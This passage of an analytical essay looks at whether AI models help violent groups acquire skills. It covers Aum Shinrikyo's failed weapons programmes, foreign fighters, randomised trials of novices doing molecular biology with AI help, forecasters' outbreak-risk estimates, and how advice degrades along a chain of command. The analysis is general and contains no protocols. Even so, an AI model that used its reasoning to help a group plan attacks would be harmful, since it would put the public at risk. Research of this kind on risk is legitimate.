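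The staff had impressive degrees, but often in the wrong subject. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done postgraduate research on viruses, while the programme depended on bacteria. Hideo Murai, the cult's "minister of science", had studied X-rays from stars and other objects in space. Tomomasa Nakagawa, who helped both men, was a doctor who had joined the cult full-time little more than a year after he qualified. GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, speaking at the launch of the study, said Endo's task required a "hands-on feel" that comes from laboratory work. The chemical programme had a better match in Masami Tsuchiya, who held a master's degree in chemistry, and written knowledge was more useful to a trained chemist. Even so, the cult never moved from laboratory quantities to production in the factory it had built.

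The cult was also in a hurry, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, kept changing his goals. His authority got new projects money and people at once. But Danzig and colleagues point out that the decision-makers were badly placed to judge the work, and that their subordinates exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Bleek describes short attention spans and little patience with technical problems. Members travelled to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine.

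The cult acted before it knew whether what it had made worked. One member fell into a vat of the supposedly deadly poison and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. Animal tests gave no clear evidence that it was toxic. The cult still sprayed it from trucks at several sites around Tokyo in 1990, and nobody noticed. Afterwards the leaders disagreed about why the attack had failed. Two decades later, even with expert help, Danzig and colleagues could only list several possible reasons.

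Too many other things went wrong at Aum for its failures to prove that tacit knowledge keeps dangerous weapons out of reach, though people often cite them as proof. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the failures to unchecked fantasy, ideological constraints and capricious leadership, none of which is a shortage of practical skill. Bleek concludes that the cult's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept. Danzig and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from the failures. The cult kept going despite accidents and wasted years, and eventually killed people with one of its weapons.

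### People who carry skill home

Foreign fighters also help show how much practice matters, since they have learned in a war what others can only read about. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer examined jihadists from Western countries between 1990 and 2010 and estimated that at most one in nine of those who went abroad to fight came back and joined a plot at home. But plots with at least one such veteran were about one and a half times as likely to result in an attack as plots without one, and about twice as likely to kill someone.

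These large differences are what one would expect if veterans have practical skills that documents do not convey. But veterans also had enough commitment to go to war, and some returned with money, contacts or orders from an organisation. Hegghammer's figures cannot show how much of the differences is due to practical skill.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that war zones still give people experience that public AI tools do not, in using a method under real conditions and against an enemy who adapts. One of their examples is a report that people linked to drug cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn about drones. They acknowledge that cartel drone attacks in Mexico grew from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, well before that report appeared. The cartels must have learned most of what they needed for those attacks in some other way.

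### Learning without a camp

*Same Kind of Different* (Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson, 2017) discusses a study by Paul Gill and colleagues of people convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom. Extreme right-wing offenders were significantly more likely than jihadist-inspired ones to have learned online. Gill and colleagues attribute this to the far right having had far fewer physical places where its followers could gain practical skills. Plotters planning more sophisticated attacks also tended to look for information online, presumably because they could not easily get it elsewhere.

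Nesser found that European jihadists usually trained in person, but they may have done so because they could. People without that option use whatever else is available. The habit of training in camps shows that camps are better, but not that instructions are useless.

The data do not show how well online learning works. Taylor and colleagues question whether a crude search that confuses the searcher should count as learning. Some offenders may have gone online only to check what a friend had already told them. The numbers can also understate the internet's role, since one member of a cell may download a document and share it with the rest. In Gill's data, 54 percent of offenders had used the internet to learn about some aspect of their plans, but only 10 percent had used it to overcome an obstacle in preparing an attack. Some of the others may never have faced an obstacle, but the gap is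 consistent with the view that the internet was more useful for general information than for solving a particular person's problem.

### How much is only unwritten?

Collins used the laser wire as an example of tacit knowledge, yet he could explain it to a journalist in three sentences, which raises a doubt about the whole argument. Once somebody has written "keep this wire short", the next builder does not need to visit anyone to learn it. MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed for this when they defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Nearly everything in the dispute depends on how often such knowledge cannot be written down.

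Collins later made the point himself in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which separates knowledge that people could state but do not from knowledge that is harder to put into words. The short wire is an example of the first kind, which people leave out because they want to keep a secret or do not realise that a stranger needs to hear it. Balancing on a bicycle is an example of the second, because it depends on how human bodies and brains work. Collins also describes collective knowledge, which, as Taber explains in a review of the book, he locates in society rather than in any one person. An example is knowing how drivers in a certain city behave at a junction, which people learn by living there and which changes as the city does.

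A long dispute among physicists shows how hard it can be to tell in advance what kind of knowledge is missing. Russian scientists reported measuring a property of sapphire crystals with a precision that others thought impossible, and laboratories in Britain and the United States could not match it. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes the mistrust that followed. A Western group finally repeated the measurement about twenty years later. Collins, who studied the episode, stressed the importance of personal contact, but he also suggested that scientists could make such results easier to repeat by adding a little more detail to their written reports. The *Nature* editorial calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

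The sceptics are probably right about much of what passes for tacit knowledge in armed groups. Much of what a trainer tells a recruit is a list of common mistakes, which anyone who has made them can write down. Stenersen found that training material has become better at teaching, which suggests that people have been doing this. But the sceptics' argument does not apply to skills that take practice, such as riding a bicycle. A recruit who has read about every common mistake still has to learn to keep his hands steady, and Aum's scientists could have read about laboratory work for years without becoming good at it. Kenney's metis includes both kinds of knowledge, so his conclusion about online manuals was sound for the manuals of 2010 but does not set a permanent limit.

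### What an adviser can do that a manual cannot

A few years after the laser was invented, an article on how to build one came about as close to a perfect manual as scientists ever produce. It included scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. Collins reports that one American laboratory decided to follow it exactly, but first phoned the people who wrote it to check the measurements. After the call, the laboratory changed the material for one part and decided to pay someone else to make that part.

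A manual gives every reader the same text and cannot answer questions, and its author never learns which sentence a reader misunderstood. When the result is wrong, the reader has to work out which of many steps caused it, and beginners are least able to do this. Taylor and colleagues similarly complained that the internet of 2017 did not necessarily give targeted answers and could overwhelm users with information.

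An AI model can explain a step again in simpler words, ask what happened and suggest which cause to check first. The forums Stenersen studied offered similar help, but the teachers were unqualified and intelligence services were monitoring the discussions. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the flexibility of a human guide with the security of working alone. The claim about security is too strong for a commercial chatbot, whose developer can see the questions, but closer to true for an open-weight model.

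How much an AI model can help depends on why the user is stuck. A physicist whose laser did not work in 1971 would have had a good chance of fixing it with a current model, even if no article mentioned the wire, because the effect of a long wire is textbook physics and the model could have worked out that it was worth checking. But the physicist would have had to describe the layout of the bench or send a photograph without knowing that the layout mattered, whereas a good human trainer in the same room would have seen the problem.

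When a learner lacks practice, a model can correct mistakes but can't do the practice for them, and only hands-on trials with novices can show how much those corrections help. ISIS reportedly trained some of Boko Haram's commanders, which suggests that groups still want human teachers. Some failures also have little to do with missing knowledge. Aum's leaders sent out trucks to spread their poison even though a colleague had already swallowed it and felt fine.

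## Can novices carry out what AI tells them?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting molecular biology tasks, half of them with help from AI models. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial because models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, and nobody knew whether they could also help beginners do the physical work. The tasks were harmless versions of the techniques that virologists use to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Few armed groups attempt anything like this, but the trial is the best evidence so far on whether beginners can use an AI model's advice to do skilled manual work.

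### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the ordinary internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so the trial did not test how much those filters would have hindered participants.

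All participants took a four-hour course on using AI models before being randomly assigned to groups, then came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set a goal for each of five tasks but gave no instructions beyond safety rules. Participants had to work out which machines to use and pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask outsiders for help. Participants could read online forums but not post on them. The staff who measured the results did not know which group each sample came from.

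The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring genetic material.

### A small gain at most

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the success rates for each task:

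| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

With only nine successes on the main measure, one or two people succeeding by luck could have changed which group did better. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI either seriously hindering novices or substantially helping them.

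The cell-growing task is more informative because more people succeeded at it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large in its favour about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5 percent. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider: 80 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5 percent of the other group, and chance alone would produce that gap less than 5 percent of the time. This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after being randomly assigned, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

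Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, the probability that AI helps is about 85 percent. They ran this analysis only because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a preplanned one. It is still good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

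AI made more difference to how far people got. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. A separate analysis of each task put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 percent. People with AI were also more likely to start a task. Some of them might have finished with more time, but an eight-week trial cannot show how many.

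More than half of the internet-only group, who had neither AI nor a teacher, managed to grow cells. This is surprising because growing cells is a standard example of tacit knowledge. It depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so biologists usually learn it by working beside someone experienced. None of the laser builders whom Collins studied in the early 1970s had succeeded from written sources alone. The difference is probably that cell growing is an old and common technique, with many videos that show how to do it.

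### Why AI did not help more

The DNA task requires a good deal of planning before anyone touches a sample, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect details at this stage. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than participants without it, but they did not ask for the correct materials any sooner.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) looked more closely at the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right components for the DNA task, but many of them had also ordered wrong ones. Because only 12 people succeeded, the original count made it look as though most had failed at the physical work. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who ordered anything used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and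 another four used a method that could not have worked.

That leaves 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Bad planning therefore stopped about as many people as poor lab technique did, and possibly more. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 (32 percent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent of the internet-only group. This estimate is generous because the people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. But 17 people had a workable plan and still failed, so correct advice would not have been enough for everyone.

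Beginners also had trouble getting good advice out of the models, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts. An expert can ask a precise question and notice when the answer is wrong, but a novice may not know which details to mention or what to ask next. Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, but those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although one could have captured details they had not thought to describe.

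Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how a practised person holds the tools, which is hard to describe in text. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People's own accounts of how much a chatbot has helped them, or would help them, may therefore be unreliable.

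### A smaller pilot and a larger gain on paper

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), tested a shorter procedure on ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which took about three days. Five people had only the internet, and five also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for two people without AI and three with it.

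A difference of one person is too small to count as evidence, as the researchers accept. They also had experts help participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The pilot's observations are more useful. In preliminary runs with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Someone who knew the machine would have ignored this instruction at once, but a beginner has to consider that the button might exist and that they have missed it. A text version seemed to solve the problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

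The gains were much larger when novices only had to submit answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study led by researchers at Scale AI, found that access to several models multiplied novices' odds of being right by 4.16. Novices with models often beat experts who could use the internet but not AI. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, the novices scored 28 percent and the experts 22 percent. But the sample was small, with ten people doing all the written tests over two months, so a few individuals' habits had a large effect on the results.

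The novices often did worse with AI than the AI would have done alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices who could consult several models scored 25 percent. About 83 percent of participants tried to check what the models told them, but checking is of limited use to someone who cannot recognise the right answer. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In Active Site's laboratory, by contrast, people went wrong by following bad plans. Novices can reject good advice or follow bad advice because they lack the background to tell the two apart.

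Participants were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, those with models were right about 45 percent of the time, and those without only 35 percent. In an armed group, such overconfidence may be more dangerous than recognised ignorance, though the danger is often to the group itself.

One of the tests, a long design problem, showed no benefit from AI. People with models scored 53 percent and people without them scored 58 percent. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the problem was based on, and they think the models would have helped mainly by finding and explaining the right source, which everybody already had. This test is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. But the explanation is plausible, and it implies that a group with a good manual or a competent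 teacher has less to gain from a chatbot than a group with neither.

### What forecasters expected, and what they concluded

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to forecast the Active Site result before seeing it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was for 12 percent of people without AI and 27 percent of people with it to complete the core tasks.

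| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, as people often do with skills that have become automatic. But the survey included only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

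The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. At first, a quarter of forecasters had answered 0.005 percent or less and a quarter had answered 1 percent or more. The second estimates were closer together, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may have come from copying.

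To connect skill with risk, the institute asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models gave a different result. If 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded and still only 5 percent without it, the median estimated probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3 percent. A fivefold increase in the success rate therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. The forecasters apparently thought that someone who could do the laboratory work would still face other obstacles. Part of the baseline risk also comes from accidents in professional laboratories, which depend little on novices' skill, so the estimated risk of a deliberate attack must have risen proportionally more than the total.

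These figures are averages of opinions about events that have rarely or never happened, so the exact numbers mean little. The method is still better than equating uplift with danger. Applying the trial to armed groups requires a similar judgement about what else could stop a skilled member from carrying out a successful attack.

### The models have changed

Companies have since replaced every model in these studies. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial wrote in an essay for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants got some of the new models partway through but did most of their work with older ones. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The essay proposes running such trials about every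 six months.

Medical trials also lag behind the release of new models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial had tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. The results of careful trials with people will nearly always describe models that many users have already stopped using.

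Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. This should help novices more than experts, who could already ask good questions and catch mistakes. The forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts, made without seeing this reanalysis, now look low.

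Newer models still have trouble planning a whole experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on designing a common laboratory procedure from start to finish. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable plan 27 percent of the time and failed to solve 14 of the 50 problems even after ten tries at each. Failures often came from omissions, such as a missing control (the comparison that shows whether an experiment has worked), and seldom from ignorance of basic facts. The researchers warn that the plans are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them.

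Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave models the records of real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each met about two in five of the criteria. When given a one-sentence hint, the models often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Novices usually cannot supply the hint that an experienced scientist could. This suggests that as models improve, the gap between novices and experienced scientists may not close as fast as the models' test scores rise.

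Professional scientists use AI a great deal, but they too get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. These scientists already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, so a shortage of those skills cannot fully explain why AI helps less with laboratory work.

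### From students to armed groups

The trial's participants had many advantages over members of a low-resource violent organisation. About four in five were undergraduates, and most studied science or engineering. On a reasoning test with an average score of 100, those who finished the trial averaged about 115. Participants with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants also had good English and reliable internet, and they took a course on using AI. A group could recruit people like this, as Aum Shinrikyo did, but most groups have few of them.

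The laboratory made an even bigger difference. Hong and colleagues did not require participants to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry one fragile product through the whole process. If a sample failed, participants soon learned of it from accurate tests, which Aum lacked. They also worked without fear of arrest and could expect experiments left overnight to be undisturbed.

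These features make the trial an overestimate of what an ordinary armed group could achieve at such tasks, but others make it an underestimate. Participants had to work alone, while members of a group can share the work and discuss what went wrong. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, and the researchers forbade them to study the tasks at home, whereas a group can continue for years, as Aum did. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, which is a weaker motive than a cause people are ready to go to prison for. A group that cannot learn a skill can also look for someone who already has it, and the researchers took more care to block this kind of help than any other.

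A feature of the trial can, however, affect ability and uplift differently. Better equipment raises the success rate of people with and without AI, so it need not change uplift, which is the gap between them. The ban on human help probably made AI look more useful than it would be to a group with a good teacher, because participants without AI could only search the web alone. Less educated users might gain more from AI because they have more to learn, or less because they cannot judge its answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped some kinds of participant more than others, but they could check only the cell-growing task, and their participants were too similar to rule out such differences.

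A group using a commercial chatbot would also face filters that the trial had switched off. In the Scale AI study, about nine in ten participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but that was in 2025, and developers have since changed both their safeguards and their models. A group using an open-weight model might face no filters, though its model would usually be weaker than the best commercial ones.

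The kind of task matters more than any of these. Most of what armed groups do is much easier than virology, and many of their members already know how to do it. Fixing the motorcycle with the blocked fuel cap takes one correct idea and five minutes' work. The trial found the clearest benefit from AI in growing cells, a task with plenty of written steps and videos, at which people usually succeeded even without AI. It found no benefit in assembling DNA, where a single wrong detail at the planning stage ruined weeks of effort. If this pattern holds elsewhere, AI advice will most help groups that are already close to succeeding, and the hardest projects will remain nearly as hard until the models stop making such mistakes.

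Each participant worked alone, so the trial did not test passing the advice on or keeping the lesson, which are two of the six steps from question to practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues also isolated their volunteers, because they were considering a lone attacker, and they note that measuring uplift in a group would need a different study design.

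## What happens to advice in a chain of command?

Active Site's volunteers put their own questions to the AI models, so nobody had to relay the answers. In an organisation, somebody usually has to, and messages change as people pass them on. In experiments published in 1920 and 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell a passage in turn, each working only from the previous version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed, but the people involved often believed they had left out nothing important. When eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl one after another, they ended up with a recognisable cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that nearly all later experiments have confirmed that longer chains produce more errors.

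### How much survives each handover

Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used Bartlett's results to explain why firms cannot keep growing without becoming less efficient. He defined control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, and called this share *a*. If every handover preserves the share *a*, *n* handovers preserve *aⁿ*. An organisation with five levels has four handovers between top and bottom. If each preserves 90 percent of what the sender meant, about 66 percent reaches the bottom (0.9⁴), compared with about 24 percent if each preserves 70 percent (0.7⁴).

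A group with only three levels may need four handovers to get advice from an AI. Suppose a rider whose motorcycle cuts out after ten minutes has to report it to a local commander, who reports it to headquarters, where someone types the question. The question takes two handovers to go up, and the answer takes two more to come down. If the commander leaves out that the engine starts again once it has cooled, the AI may give advice that is correct for a different fault.

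The losses matter more when the advice is complicated. If advice consists of ten details, and each has an independent 66 percent chance of arriving intact, the chance that all ten do is about 1.6 percent. Some advice is still useful with a few errors, such as a food schedule with two wrong dates. But in Active Site's DNA task, one wrong component could ruin the whole attempt.

*Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used questionnaires from 2,363 people in 215 departments of ordinary workplaces. Control over results passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but control over how people behaved at work hardly carried over from one level to the next and seemed to depend on local conditions. An order to deliver food by Friday would be an example of the first kind of control, and instructions for repairing an engine an example of the second. The study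 measured styles of management, not what happened to particular messages, so it is only indirect evidence about advice. But it suggests that leaders can pass on what they want done more reliably than an AI's explanation of how to do it.

Williamson assumed that nothing systematically corrects the errors. In practice people ask for a message again, check that others have understood it and notice when the result is wrong. If they corrected half the errors at each handover, the share kept each time would rise from 70 to 85 percent, and four handovers would keep about 52 percent instead of 24. A listener who knows the subject can also repair a garbled message. A mechanic who hears "replace the cap, then check the coil" may realise that somebody has swapped the verbs. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject an earlier attempt to build correction into the model on the grounds that a copy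 cannot be more faithful than its original, but the mechanic's corrected version would be more faithful than the message as heard. Groups with few mechanics will have fewer people who can make such corrections, so they will probably lose more at each handover as well as understanding less at the end.

Phones also weaken the analogy with Bartlett's experiments, because members can forward an AI's reply word for word. But the recipient doesn't see the conversation that produced the reply, and may apply advice about one motorcycle to another with a different fault.

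Even when people can copy a message perfectly, each handover takes time, and they may have reasons to change it. Williamson expected some loss when everyone wanted the same thing, and more when subordinates had aims of their own. He also applied the argument to information moving up the chain, quoting the economist Kenneth Boulding, who thought that the leaders of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be operating in "purely imaginary worlds". In Aum Shinrikyo, for example, subordinates exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. An AI at headquarters cannot correct for this if its user has only the exaggerated reports to work from.

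### Who gets to ask the AI

Williamson's model is about the orders that pass down a hierarchy. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model in which a hierarchy exists mainly to save experts' time. Workers learn to solve common problems themselves and pass the rare or difficult ones up to specialists. This makes sense when expertise is expensive to acquire and it is hard to know in advance who can solve a particular problem. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early evidence supports many of the theory's main implications.

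Simple arithmetic shows why AI could push such an organisation in either direction. Suppose each member meets one problem a day and can solve a share z of them. A specialist works T hours a day and spends h hours helping with each problem they can't solve, so the specialist can support T / (h(1 − z)) members. If members solve 60 percent of their problems, help takes an hour and the specialist works eight hours a day, one specialist can support 20 members.

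Suppose that every member may ask an AI, and that this raises the share of problems they solve themselves from 60 to 80 percent. Half as many problems then go up the chain, so one specialist can support 40 members. The group needs fewer specialists and perhaps fewer levels, which would also reduce the losses in Williamson's model.

If only the specialist may ask the AI, the organisation instead becomes more centralised. Suppose AI cuts the time the specialist needs for each answer from an hour to fifteen minutes. Members still solve only 60 percent of their problems themselves, but one specialist can now support 80 members. Because help is easier to get, members have less reason to learn anything difficult, and more of the group's knowledge comes from one person.

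The effect of AI on a group depends partly on who has permission to use it. Dedicated AI units like Boko Haram's suggest that some groups restrict its use to a central team, but leaders may find this hard to enforce when ordinary members have their own phones.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to Garicano's model and found that who benefits most depends on whether the AI can act without supervision. An AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it gives them expert help without competing for their jobs. An AI that can also do the work mainly helps the most knowledgeable, who can hand over routine tasks and use their expertise on a larger scale. Total output is higher when the AI can act without supervision.

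Ide and Talamàs's distinction between AI that advises and AI that does the work is useful here, although they modelled wages and office work, and armed groups do not hire in an open labour market. An AI can only advise on manual work such as repairing an engine, but it can do much of the work of keeping accounts or writing propaganda. On their theory, AI should help untrained members most with manual tasks and experienced organisers most with desk work.

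The benefit to untrained members is probably smaller than the theory suggests. In the model, a worker who gets help from an adviser who knows enough solves the problem. In the Scale AI study, novices using AI often did worse than the AI alone. Much of the AI's knowledge evidently never reached their answers.

Garicano's model also treats knowledge as a single scale, so that anyone higher up can solve everything that people below them can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead gives each problem two kinds of difficulty, and a person or machine must know enough about both to solve it. Suppose a repair requires a score of 7 out of 10 on how engines work and 6 on the motorcycle's history. The AI scores 9 and 2, and the rider scores 3 and 8, so neither can solve the problem alone, but together they can.

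This favours letting the rider ask the AI. A specialist at headquarters may write better questions, but knows about the motorcycle only from reports relayed by other people. Centralising the AI therefore works best for problems that are much the same everywhere, such as drafting a letter, and worst for those that depend on what somebody in the field can see.

### Why secrecy makes control expensive

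Leaders of an armed group may restrict access to AI even when wider access would give better answers. Shapiro (2008) argues in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* that such leaders face a trade-off between security and control. They have to leave planning, fundraising and recruitment to subordinates who often disagree with them. To keep subordinates in line, leaders need to receive reports and send instructions, but each communication gives the authorities another chance to find the group. Training involves the same trade-off, since recruits who learn together can identify one another after an arrest.

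Many groups accept some of this risk. Shapiro found that organisations as different as Fatah, Aum Shinrikyo, the Italian Red Brigades and al-Qaeda produced organisation charts, expense reports and other ordinary paperwork. Some leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah made members account for their travel costs. Shapiro argues that subordinates also learn from such requirements what their leaders care about, so the paperwork carries information down the chain as well as up.

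His sources show the risk of keeping records. They come from a US Defense Department database of more than a million documents that American forces and others captured in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere. Groups that wrote nothing down are missing from the database, so it shows that some clandestine groups keep detailed records but not how common the practice is.

Shapiro gives several reasons why leaders and operatives disagree. People recruited for their skill at violence often want more of it than is politically useful. Operatives in hiding also receive different information than their leaders do, and isolation can make them value action for its own sake. In 1999 the leader of Jemaah Islamiyah ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to Ambon, in eastern Indonesia. The command's members resisted for several months because they saw the violence there as a political conflict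 between locals and migrants, not a religious one. They had understood the order, so clearer communication would not have helped.

Shapiro's formal model separates the risk of communicating from the problem of disagreement. A leader knows the best choice, θ, but an operative does not. The leader can send a message about θ, but this raises the risk that the government will identify the group and the operation will fail. The operative prefers θ − d, where d measures how far the two disagree. Even when they agree (d = 0), the leader has to decide whether the message is worth the risk. When they disagree, the operative also has reason to doubt what the leader says, so even a message that gets through may have little effect.

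AI could ease part of this problem. An operative who can get technical help from a phone has less need to contact headquarters. But the operative cannot learn the leaders' political priorities from the AI, and those are the information that matters in Shapiro's model. Operatives who no longer depend on their leaders for expertise may also be harder to discipline, so leaders may have a reason to keep the AI to themselves. No study has tested whether they do.

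Like other paperwork, a chat history preserves lessons for the next person who uses the phone, but it also leaves evidence for anyone who seizes it. If the group uses a commercial chatbot, the developer may have a copy too.

### Four ways to organise a group

Armed groups resolve this trade-off in different ways. Kilberg (2012), in *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, studied 246 groups that were active between 1970 and 2007 and had carried out at least ten attacks. He sorted them into four structures by whether they had a leader, at least one specialised unit (such as a political wing), and a central executive that coordinated their actions. Kilberg did not study AI, so the table's last column is an inference from each structure.

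| Structure | Leader | Specialised units | Central command | Kilberg's example | Likely path of AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No | No | No | Earth Liberation Front | Stays with whoever asked |
| All-channel | Yes | No | No | Weather Underground | Spreads sideways between members |
| Hub-spoke | Yes | Yes | No | Al-Qaeda before 2001 | Goes through the centre, but local units decide whether to use it |
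| Bureaucracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hizballah | Comes down the chain as an order |

Bureaucracies were more common in countries that were poor, unfree or politically unstable. The odds of a market or all-channel group, relative to a bureaucracy, rose by about 2 percent for each additional year a country's political system had lasted. Among state-sponsored groups, the odds of a market structure relative to a bureaucracy were about 87 percent lower. Kilberg thinks weak police forces allow a group to have departments and a headquarters, while strong ones force it to disperse. He had no direct measure of police quality, so he used national income, which he admits is rather crude. Semmelbeck, in a dissertation on terrorist groups, also finds that a group's environment affects whether it centralises.

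Kilberg's results suggest that central command is most common where phone networks are worst and trained specialists are hardest to find. Groups there may depend heavily on relaying advice and be poorly equipped to correct mistakes. But a group in a poor country is not necessarily poor itself, especially if a state funds it.

A single label can also hide large changes over time. Kilberg lists ETA as hub-spoke, but *Organizing for Resistance* (Heger, Jung and Wong, 2012) describes it as a loose collection of factions that became a hierarchy in the 1970s.

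### Are hierarchical groups more lethal?

Hierarchy can distort messages, but Heger and colleagues argue that hierarchical groups still perform better than loose networks, because a hierarchy has one source of instructions, can punish people who ignore them and lets members specialise. They tested this on about 19,000 attacks between 1970 and 2010, measuring performance by the number of people killed or injured in each attack.

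They had no direct measure of structure for most groups, so they counted a group as hierarchical if it had few bases and also provided services such as schools or health care. They reasoned that only a centralised group with specialised units could do both. A stricter measure also required the group to be nationalist. The models controlled for whether the group was religious or state-sponsored, whether the attack was a suicide attack and several other factors. They excluded five attacks that each killed or injured more than 1,000 people.

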